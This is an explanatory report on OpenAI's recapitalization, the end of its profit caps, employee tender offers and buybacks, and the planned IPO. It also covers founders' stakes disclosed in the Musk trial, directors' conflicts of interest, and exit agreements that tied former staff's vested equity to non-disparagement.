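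But the critics' argument is weaker if the caps were rising. After ten years of 20% annual increases, the model's $1 trillion cap becomes about $6.2 trillion. With a total payout of $5 trillion, the nonprofit would then get nothing under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. Even at $10 trillion, it would gain only about $1.2 trillion from keeping the caps, compared with $6.4 trillion if they were fixed. OpenAI had apparently agreed to give away much of the nonprofit's potential gains years before anyone proposed a recapitalization, and with far less public debate.

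New fundraising under the old terms would also have hurt the nonprofit, because each new capped investor would have been paid before it. If the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026 had come with a cap of five times the investment, another $610 billion would have had to go to others before the nonprofit was paid. Altman wrote in his letter that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. At that scale, the nonprofit might never have collected on its claim, even with modest caps.

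Altman's point about competition is less convincing, at least in its most obvious sense. If many companies build AGI and competition keeps profits down, OpenAI is unlikely to earn enough for the caps to matter, and the nonprofit loses little when they are removed. But investors insisted on removing them, which suggests they saw a real chance of profits above the caps. A valuation of $1.25 trillion a year later suggests they still do.

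A better version of his argument is that competition had made the cap expensive. In 2019, people who wanted to invest in a company trying to build AGI, or to work for one, had few choices. By 2025, OpenAI's competitors were offering both groups ordinary stock with no limit on returns. A researcher with a similar job offer from Anthropic or xAI would have needed extra pay to accept a capped claim, and an investor would have wanted a lower price. On this reading, the cap was expensive because the possible profits were still huge. That is a good business reason for removing it, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit received a fair price for its claim, and it undermines any suggestion that the claim was worth little.

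Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends on the total of the caps, how fast they were rising and the odds of extreme success. OpenAI has not published the total, the rate of increase or the analysis its advisers used. Nearly all the directors who approved the deal for the nonprofit would also sit on the company's board. None of this proves that the price was too low, but the public has largely had to trust that it was fair.

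### The Foundation's stock and warrant

One advantage of stock is that the Foundation can use it before OpenAI has paid out any profits. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. So far the Foundation has given away little of that money. It awarded only about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to a tax filing reported by *The New York Times* and quoted on Slashdot. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of the $130 billion exists only on paper, so the Foundation has to sell shares or wait for other income before it can give most of it away.

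New investment dilutes the Foundation just as it dilutes employees. If OpenAI has to raise hundreds of billions more, the Foundation's percentage will keep falling, and so will the public's share of any later success. Under the profit cap, new investors could not reduce the nonprofit's percentage of the money above the caps, but each one could increase the amount OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit received any of that money.

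The interests of the Foundation and the staff can differ. The Decoder (2026), citing The Information, reported that the Foundation might sell several billion dollars of its own shares in the 2026 round to limit dilution for existing shareholders. If investors buy the Foundation's shares instead of newly issued ones, employees keep a slightly larger percentage of the company. The Foundation gets cash it can spend on grants but gives up any future growth in the value of the shares it sells.

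The warrant is the only part of the new arrangement that resembles the old claim on extreme success. It requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Judging by the 2026 funding rounds, the price roughly doubled in the first year, so it would now have to rise by only about 12% a year to reach that threshold. At the end of 2025, the Foundation valued its rights to further shares at about a fifth of the value of the stock it already held.

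If the warrant pays out, the new shares will dilute employees' holdings, reducing their gain from the end of the caps in the outcome where that gain is largest. OpenAI's public description does not give the formula for the number of new shares, so employees cannot calculate the size of the reduction.

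## How have staff and former staff sold their holdings?

Staff and former staff have mostly sold their equity in deals that OpenAI organized or approved. The deals reported since late 2024 total about $16 billion. Until June 2024, the company gave former employees much less access to such sales than it gave current employees.

### How a tender offer works

The late 2024 offer is a useful example because many of its terms became public. OpenAI first agreed on a price and a maximum amount with a buyer. SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion in equity at $210 a unit (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*). This price matched the $157 billion valuation from a funding round two months earlier. Individual holders could accept the price or keep their units, but they could not negotiate.

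OpenAI also limited sales to holders who had received their units more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a time when the company had more than 2,000 staff. Each could offer up to $10 million in vested units.

The holders then had until December 24 to decide. US law requires a company to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same tender offer. In earlier rounds, OpenAI had disclosed detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft, according to an internal document that CNBC obtained. An offer could therefore give former employees a rare look at the company's finances.

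The eligible units were worth $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to spend. If everyone had tried to sell all they could, OpenAI would have had to turn some sellers away, and under its rules, current employees had priority.

The price of staff sales does not always follow the latest funding round. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that in August 2025 OpenAI was discussing a staff sale at a $500 billion valuation while still collecting money from investors at $300 billion. At those valuations, employees would receive roughly two-thirds more for their equity than the company was getting for its own. The funding round's terms dated from the spring, and demand had grown since.

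OpenAI gets no money when outside investors buy shares from staff, but Fortune (2025) explained that big startups use such sales to reward and keep employees, and that a sale could help OpenAI staff turn down Meta's nine-figure pay offers. The effect on any one employee is less certain, because the prospect of another sale is a reason to stay, but someone who has already sold $10 million in equity can afford to quit.

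### The rounds since 2021

OpenAI told staff it would try to hold a tender offer about once a year, depending on the company's performance and the market. Reports of the early rounds are incomplete, and the table has a dash where a reliable figure is missing.

| Date | Valuation | Buyers | Amount | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | — | — | — | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff in at least two of the first three rounds |
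| April to June 2023 | $27–29 billion | Outside investors | — | As above |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | $86 billion | Group led by Thrive Capital | — | As above |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | $1.5–1.6 billion | $10 million, with at least $2 million guaranteed to former staff |
| By August 2025 | $300 billion | SoftBank | $1 billion | — |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | $6.6 billion | $30 million |
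| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI | About $7 billion | — |

Sumability's *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer* describes a 2021 sale at a valuation of about $29 billion. This is probably the 2023 round with the wrong date, since OpenAI reached that valuation only in early 2023.

The next round was pending when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported its completion the following February. Thrive Capital, the venture capital firm that led the round, bought shares again in October 2025.

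SoftBank's $1 billion purchase in 2025 was separate from the larger October sale, and negotiations for it began earlier. Those who sold to SoftBank did so at a $300 billion valuation, a few months before colleagues sold at $500 billion.

### Former staff and people at competitors

Before June 2024, former OpenAI employees usually had to wait months longer than current staff to sell their equity, CNBC found. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell no more than $2 million, compared with $10 million for current employees. Someone with $10 million in eligible units who resigned before one of those rounds could therefore sell $8 million less in it, though they still owned the units.

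Former employees at competing companies could not take part in the official tender offer. OpenAI instead arranged for them to sell directly to the company or to an investor it had approved. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former staff had received the same price in the past, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed when they left. But OpenAI warned in its exit paperwork that those who refused to sign could not join future sales.

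OpenAI gave two reasons for separating current and former employees. First, it wanted to avoid delaying current employees' sales and to learn how much they wished to sell before agreeing on terms for those who had left. Second, it wanted to keep sensitive information from competitors, because everyone in an official tender offer had to receive the same disclosures. The second reason is fairly convincing, since few companies would willingly disclose unannounced negotiations to a competitor's employees. But neither reason explains why former employees who didn't work for a competitor had a limit one-fifth as high as current employees did. The lower limit did leave more of the buyers' money for current staff, whom OpenAI wanted to keep.

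Lawyers disagreed about how serious this was. One told CNBC that there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over the treatment of people at competitors. California, where OpenAI is based, bans most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and a financial penalty for doing so might have a similar effect. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was being aggressive but said that many private companies keep wide discretion over such sales. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell stock before a listing, warned that it could hurt morale, since current employees would eventually leave too.

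The lower limit ended up making some former employees richer. Suppose one of them wanted to sell $10 million in units at the $86 billion valuation but could sell only $2 million. The remaining $8 million would have grown to about $46 million by October 2025, before dilution. Former employees could not have known this in 2024, and they bore the risk that the price would fall. The later gain also did not help anyone who needed the money sooner to buy a house or pay for medical care.

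### The change of June 2024

OpenAI reversed most of these rules within weeks of the first reports about them. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reports that the company sent a document through its equity software promising current and former staff the same sales limit. Former employees working for competitors could now join the official offers on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any clause that let it force holders to sell at "fair market value," which some holders had feared could pay them $0.

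Current staff kept one advantage, which was priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. In that case, OpenAI would reduce the amounts that former employees could sell.

The late-2024 offer was the first test of this rule. Every eligible current employee could sell up to the full $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million, the old ceiling, and might be able to sell more if SoftBank had money left. Eligible units totaled $2 billion and SoftBank had $1.6 billion to spend, so any shortfall, up to $400 million, would have fallen on former staff. Goldman pointed out that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, appeared to qualify. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees were selling.

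The priority rule probably made no difference in October 2025, because investors were willing to buy more than holders wanted to sell. Former employees gain most from the 2024 change when a sale attracts plenty of buyers. If investors lost enthusiasm for AI, former staff would again be the first to lose the chance to sell, at a time when they might most want the cash.

### The October 2025 sale

More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion in equity in October 2025, less than four weeks before the recapitalization. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million at the request of investors, who wanted to buy more.

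The average was about $11 million per person, but the money was not evenly spread:

| Group | Number of people | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who reached the limit | About 75 | $2.25 billion | $30 million |
| All other sellers | At least 525 | $4.35 billion | At most $8.3 million |

So about one seller in eight received roughly a third of the money. The second average is an upper limit because there were more than 600 sellers, and a typical seller in that group may have received much less. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* stated that all 600 became millionaires, but that does not follow from an average.

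Under the old, lower limit, the 75 largest sellers could have sold at most $750 million in total, instead of $2.25 billion. The whole sale would then have come to at most $5.1 billion, less than the $6 billion OpenAI had originally planned.

Many employees could not sell because, according to Newsio (2025), the offer was open only to people who had held their equity for more than two years, so anyone hired after the autumn of 2023 had to wait. Clark described the planned rule as two years of work at the company. Someone who joined in 2021, left after 18 months and kept their vested units would qualify under Newsio's version but not Clark's. The Decoder also described a holding period, which makes Newsio's version more likely. Existing investors could not sell in this round, so they did not compete with staff for buyers.

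Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025) lists the buyers as Thrive, SoftBank, the investment firm Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. OpenAI had authorized the sale of up to $10.3 billion in shares, but holders sold about two-thirds of that. Newsio reported that people inside the company took the low participation as a sign of confidence in its future.

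That may be partly right, though there were other reasons to hold back. People who reached the $30 million limit could not sell more, and each sale brought a large tax bill. Some may also have had as much money as they could use for the moment. By the March 2026 funding round, the $3.7 billion in equity that holders could have sold but didn't would have been worth about $5.4 billion.

### The 2026 buyback

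The next sale was even larger. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI itself had bought about $7 billion in shares from current and former employees, at a price based on its $852 billion valuation from March.

Unlike a sale to investors, the buyback required OpenAI to spend its own cash, an amount equal to about 6% of the $122 billion raised in March. Holders who kept their stock came to own a slightly larger percentage of the company, as long as OpenAI did not reissue the shares it bought. OpenAI also had a possible conflict of interest over the price, because its executives knew more about the business than the sellers did.

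In November, investors put in new money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Deutscher. Employees who had sold in August received about a third less per share than those investors paid. This does not show that OpenAI underpaid them, because the March price may well have looked fair, or even generous, when the company set the terms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that growth had been slow in the first half of the year and sped up only after a new model came out in June.

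Those terms apparently reached staff by June. *OpenAI IPO Delayed to 2027 as Company Focuses on Self-Learning AI* (2026), a brief item on a personal website, gives the price as $687.69 a share. If that is correct, OpenAI had about 1.24 billion shares, far fewer than the 23 billion it is authorized to issue. The old units may therefore have become new shares at close to one for one, rather than the much higher ratio the authorized number might suggest, but the source is too weak to settle this.

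These sales are unusually large, even for Silicon Valley. Carta, which manages ownership records for startups, counted about $1.7 billion in staff sales at private companies in 2025, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's October sale alone was nearly four times as large, so Carta's count evidently left it out. In the same report, Javier Avalos, chief executive of the market data firm Caplight, says that companies feel pressure to offer a sale once employees have held fully vested stock for some time.

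Some employees prefer to wait for a stock market listing. According to the same report, a staff sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026 came to less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because employees expected a better price after the company went public. OpenAI staff had a similar choice in August, but their company had no firm date for its listing.

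### Giving equity to charity

OpenAI has also held "donation rounds," in which current employees could give some of their vested equity to charity. According to messages CNBC saw in 2024, future rounds would probably be open only to active employees and might not happen at all. The equal-treatment document of June 2024 did not mention donations, so it did not promise former employees access to these rounds.

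This restriction can be expensive because US donors owe no capital gains tax on stock they give directly to charity. Suppose a former employee has held $1 million in equity for several years and paid nothing for it. If they sell it and donate the full $1 million, they owe about $200,000 in federal capital gains tax, which they would have avoided by donating the units directly. They can usually deduct the $1 million from their taxable income either way, within annual limits.

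Some people who sold in October 2025 put part of their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that manages money for many donors. The donor gets the tax deduction in the year of the gift but can wait years before recommending which organizations should receive the money. The charity legally owns the money from the start, so the donor cannot take it back.

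The October sale made such gifts especially attractive. Federal law generally limits the deduction for gifts of appreciated stock to 30% of a donor's income for the year. Someone with $30 million in income from the sale could deduct a gift of up to $9 million and reduce their federal tax by about $1.8 million. In a year without a sale, the same person might have had too little income to use most of the deduction.

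Like employees, a donor-advised fund that receives private stock has to wait for a tender offer, another approved sale or a listing before it can sell. Employees who give shares away no longer profit from them personally if OpenAI grows, but the causes they support still do, which could give some employees another reason to want the company to succeed.

### The planned stock market listing

After an initial public offering (IPO), holders would no longer depend on company-run sales. OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed the first paperwork with US regulators. Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) reported that the company disclosed the filing only because it expected a leak. In a statement reproduced by Live Bitcoin News, OpenAI said that it had not chosen a date and that "it may be a while."

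Executives then gave staff several timetables for going public. In June Altman told them to expect a listing "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). In August Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a staff meeting that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth was strong (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Altman ruled out 2026 the following month.

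Altman cited safety as the reason for the delay. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly, and Altman said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public." Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a frightening future than about present concerns. OpenAI also had business reasons to wait. Dina reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue while OpenAI's losses were widening, and that OpenAI had earlier signaled it might wait for a higher price. Friar also argued that the March funding gave OpenAI flexibility. Safety may have been a sincere reason too, but the delay is weak evidence of that because it also suited OpenAI's finances.

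Anthropic went public first, on November 19. Earlier that month, Brockman had said he believed OpenAI would be ready to do so in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Kitson also reported that OpenAI wanted more money in case its listing was delayed again.

Even after a listing, most employees would probably have to wait before selling. Companies and their banks usually ask existing shareholders not to sell for about six months, a restriction called a lock-up. This is meant to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price in the first weeks. OpenAI has not announced its terms, and some companies let staff sell part of their stock early.

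Employees cannot sell their shares during a lock-up, even if the price falls. Someone with $5 million in stock at the offering price would have $3.5 million if the shares fell by 30% before the lock-up ended. Employees with newer restricted stock units might also owe income tax before they could sell, though companies often withhold some of the shares to pay it.

Once the lock-up after an IPO ended, OpenAI would no longer be able to choose which former employees could sell or cap the dollar amount they sold. They could sell through an ordinary broker and read the same quarterly reports as any other investor. Giving shares to charity would also be simpler, because donors of publicly traded stock do not need an appraisal to claim the deduction.

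Current employees would have less freedom to sell. Trading on important information that the public does not have is illegal, so listed companies commonly restrict staff sales to certain weeks after they publish their results. Most former employees would not face those restrictions, and for the first time they might find it easier to sell than current employees.

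## What did founders and executives gain?

The employees who sold the most equity in October 2025 received $30 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, owns a stake worth almost $30 billion. He disclosed it in May 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, where Musk was suing him, Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Because of these claims, Musk's lawyers could question them about their personal finances, and their answers included figures that OpenAI had never published.

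| Person | Role at OpenAI | Stake in May 2026 | Rough share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president | Almost $30 billion | 3.5% |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and former chief scientist | About $7 billion | 0.8% |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | No direct stake, small indirect interest | Not disclosed |

### Brockman's stake

Brockman testified that he had invested no money of his own, Newsday (2026) reported. He had once promised to donate $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He received a large stake in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Founders of ordinary startups also get most of their shares for little or no money, but OpenAI's for-profit arm had received assets from a charity whose early work was funded by donors.

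Removing the profit cap may have mattered far more to Brockman than to most employees. Assuming the partnership was worth $3 billion in 2019 and he received 10% of it, later diluted to 3.5% by fundraising, his original stake would have been worth $300 million. A cap of 100 times that value would have let him collect $30 billion, about what he has now, but a cap of ten times would have limited him to $3 billion. Depending on his cap, he could have gained anything from nothing to most of his fortune from the change.

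WIRED also reported that OpenAI's employees together held about 25% of the company's shares, which would be worth about $213 billion at the March 2026 valuation. If that figure includes Brockman, he alone would own about a seventh of it. The 25% figure is only a rough guide, because the same article put the Foundation's share at 27%, more than the Foundation held even before the March round.

### The journal

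Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, questioned Brockman about a line in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* dates the entry to 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates it to August 2018, but 2017 is more likely because Brockman was considering in the same entry whether to accept Musk as OpenAI's leader, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

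Brockman told the jury that he had been at "a fork in the road." The founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company, and they could either accept Musk's terms or build it without him. Brockman said he had felt he would be content with either choice if he could reach a billion dollars. Molo then asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI with "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left. Molo repeated the question several times, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that Brockman "hasn't really answered" it. Brockman also said that he had asked Altman how to donate his money, according to Sherwood News.

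When Molo asked how such a fortune fit with a nonprofit mission, Brockman said, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE (2026)). He also denied that the stake breached his duty to humanity and said OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history.

Brockman wrote the 2017 entry privately, so it is good evidence of what was on his mind and harder to dismiss than the testimony he gave almost nine years later, with $30 billion and his job to defend. It shows that he thought about his own wealth while he was helping to choose OpenAI's structure, but not that wealth decided the matter. In the same entry he also doubted that he wanted Musk as a leader, and a person might write down a financial hope and then act for other reasons. To tell which motive was stronger, we would need a case in which the mission and the money favored different choices. Musk's lawyers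 also chose which entries to read aloud, and they had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging ones.

His later conduct is a little more revealing. If a billion dollars was enough for him, he could have given away most of the rest and still met his own goals. He may still plan to, and he cannot easily sell his shares until OpenAI lists them. But he could have made a binding pledge without selling anything, and he did not tell the jury that he had.

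In another note, from November 2017, Brockman wrote after a breakfast with Sutskever that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b corp then it was a lie." He presumably meant a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI later took. The note supports Musk's complaint that his co-founders misled him about their plans, but they could have done so for the sake of the mission, for money or to escape his control.

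### Sutskever's stake

Sutskever confirmed a stake of roughly $7 billion under questioning by Musk's lawyer on May 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). The stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, 97.9 WEVE reported. The increase roughly matches the rise in OpenAI's share price over those months.

He made that $2 billion on paper after leaving OpenAI. He had helped dismiss Altman in 2023, before changing sides. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." He gave testimony that could hurt the company despite his financial stake, though a witness under oath has less choice about this than a former employee deciding whether to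 write an open letter.

### Altman's indirect interests

Altman says he owns no direct equity in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Altman had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity, without mentioning this interest, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman says the interest is small, but senators might still have wanted to know about it.

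In September 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI was discussing giving Sam Altman a 7% stake. At the company's $157 billion valuation the following month, that stake would have been worth about $11 billion. Altman told staff that he had no plan to take a giant stake, and he still had no direct equity two years later.

Altman's larger conflicts of interest come from other companies. A document shown at the trial listed his stakes, worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). They included $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, an anti-aging company. He also owned a large stake in Reddit when OpenAI negotiated a content deal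 with it in 2024.

Altman testified that he had recused himself from such deals. When Molo asked what this involved at Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms" (GeekWire). But he had already asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal, Reuters reported. He could therefore have influenced the result without voting.

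Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter asking him about conflicts of interest. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. Altman owns roughly a third of Helion, so his stake would have risen on paper from $1.7 billion to nearly $12 billion. The gain would have been worth almost as much as the 7% stake in OpenAI that he said he was not getting. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal channel about the investment because they feared their comments would end up in court.

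Brockman also had financial interests outside OpenAI. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, in his family office, which manages Altman's investments. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result." When Molo asked about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman said he did not know that he would "say it quite like that," according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Brockman also owned shares in the chip company Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it.

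Altman now calls his refusal of equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing," because most people do not think about money that way (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). People who see no obvious reward do tend to look for a hidden one. But owning OpenAI stock would not have removed his interest in Helion, and it would have given him a new reason to favor profit over the mission. When his interviewer suggested that he did the job for power, Altman said that would be "closer to true," and that he also wanted interesting work and a chance to leave his mark.

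### Rules for directors

The 2019 rules let only a minority of directors hold stakes and barred those directors from votes where money and the mission might conflict. This dealt with only some of these problems. The board announced in March 2019 had eight members, including Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, so at most three could hold stakes. If only Brockman and Sutskever held stakes, the other six directors would have decided on payouts. The rules thus kept the two co-founders from voting themselves money, even though they ran much of the company.

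But the rule applied only to stakes in OpenAI itself. Altman could apparently vote as a disinterested director while owning part of a company that might sell to OpenAI. The rule also covered only board votes, not executives' daily work. Brockman testified that he took part in discussions about deals with Cerebras and the data center operator CoreWeave, both of which he had invested in. He believed he had disclosed his stakes to Shivon Zilis, then a director, Sherwood News reported.

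It is unclear whether equivalent rules survived the recapitalization. When describing the new structure publicly, OpenAI and Taylor emphasize the Foundation's control and its stock, not limits on what directors may own. After Altman's return in 2023, the new board reportedly assigned an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, but OpenAI did not disclose the details. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked for a briefing on the audit committee and for every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015.

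Directors must now consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, says in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that the nonprofit's safety committee has a sole duty to the mission and can supposedly stop the release of a model. The 2019 rule took the vote away from people with a financial stake, whereas the current rule requires directors to ignore financial interests when they vote. The current rule is harder to enforce, because outsiders can check who owns shares more easily than they can check why somebody voted a certain way.

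A stock market listing would not necessarily bring the old limits back. American stock exchanges generally require a majority of independent directors, but a director who owns shares can still count as independent. Investors usually like directors to own stock because it gives them a reason to protect its value, which is the incentive that had worried OpenAI's founders. A listing would at least require the company to publish what its directors and top executives own.

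### Musk's interests and the verdict

Musk had his own reasons to attack OpenAI. He owns a competitor, xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which he was preparing to take public during the trial. In 2025 he made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI. Altman testified that in early talks about a for-profit company, Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity himself, according to Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk wanted 90 percent of OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that Musk had supported a for-profit structure as long as he could control it.

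Musk had donated about $38 million, and he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the recapitalization, which would have badly damaged a competitor of his. Two days before the trial, he asked Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman proposed that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America," according to an OpenAI court filing. The judge did not let the jury see the message.

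These interests are a reason to doubt Musk's account of events, but Brockman and Sutskever confirmed the size of the stakes under oath. Former OpenAI employees had also filed their own critical brief in the case.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public (2026)). The jurors did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

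The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves wrongly. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, The Decoder reported. The judge suggested he would have difficulty winning the appeal, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and she thought the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

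## How was vested equity used to keep former staff silent?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a secret agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, but the possibility of losing it could still keep people silent. The threat was based on terms that employees had accepted years earlier, when they joined.

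### The joining papers

Employees received their units under grant agreements tied to the company agreement of Aestas, the entity that held staff equity. Under the 2023 version of that agreement, which OpenAI drafted, anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" against the company and its other members. If they missed the deadline, Aestas would cancel all their units, including vested ones, effective the day they left. If an employee died, their estate had to sign within the same 60 days.

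A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events. Companies often ask for one in exchange for severance pay, and someone with no grievance gives up little by signing. A new employee who read the Aestas agreement closely would have expected to give up the right to bring some lawsuits on leaving, but would have found nothing in the clause about giving up the right to criticize OpenAI.

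### The agreement staff received when they left

OpenAI (2024) reminded a resigning employee by letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units." Much of the accompanying document, titled "General Release," waived the employee's claims for discrimination, wrongful termination, retaliation and many other things, but it also placed lifelong restrictions on what the employee could say.

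The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so including "disparaging" and "derogatory" mainly barred damaging statements that were true. The promise had no end date. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and equity holders, so a former employee could break it by criticizing Altman or a large investor.

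A separate clause required the employee to keep the terms confidential "now and forever." They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but they were liable if, for example, their spouse then told a friend. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. The published text mentions only the "terms," so a former employee might have been allowed to say that they had signed something, but few would have wanted to risk millions of dollars to find out.

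Under the agreement, all the employee received in return was permission to keep the units they had already earned. OpenAI added no severance pay. An employee who refused to sign could lose their units within 60 days. If an employee signed but later broke the agreement, OpenAI could seek damages, legal fees and the return of the equity, even years later and over an interview or a critical post. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would hear most disputes.

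The document made exceptions for giving information to government agencies, obeying court orders, exercising certain labor rights and disclosing sexual harassment. It mainly kept employees from speaking freely to journalists, researchers, former colleagues and the public, the people most likely to act on a warning about conduct that was worrying but legal.

Vox found two cases in which OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60. When one of these employees asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks and received an email saying that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book." Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

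Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, reports that OpenAI extended the signing deadline when people pushed back. A lawyer who drafts such agreements contacted him to defend OpenAI. The lawyer thought it normal to ask people who receive equity for a non-disparagement promise, but objected to presenting it as a release of claims and considered seven days to sign unacceptable.

### Exclusion from sales and forced redemption

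After one employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. Instead, Vox reported, it sent new papers warning that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. According to CNBC, the exit papers also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI," which could apply even to people who had signed everything.

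A ban on selling could cost a former employee a great deal even if OpenAI never cancelled their units, because tender offers were almost the only way to turn units into cash. Suppose a researcher left in early 2024 with vested units worth $4 million at the latest sale price. If OpenAI barred them from tender offers, they could collect only if the company later changed its mind, listed its shares or paid out profits. If they thought there was a 50% chance of that, the ban would reduce the units' value to them by about $2 million, before any allowance for the wait.

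Vague rules might also keep the researcher quiet without any explicit warning from OpenAI. If the researcher thought a critical article would raise the risk of exclusion by ten percentage points, publishing it would cost them $200,000 on average.

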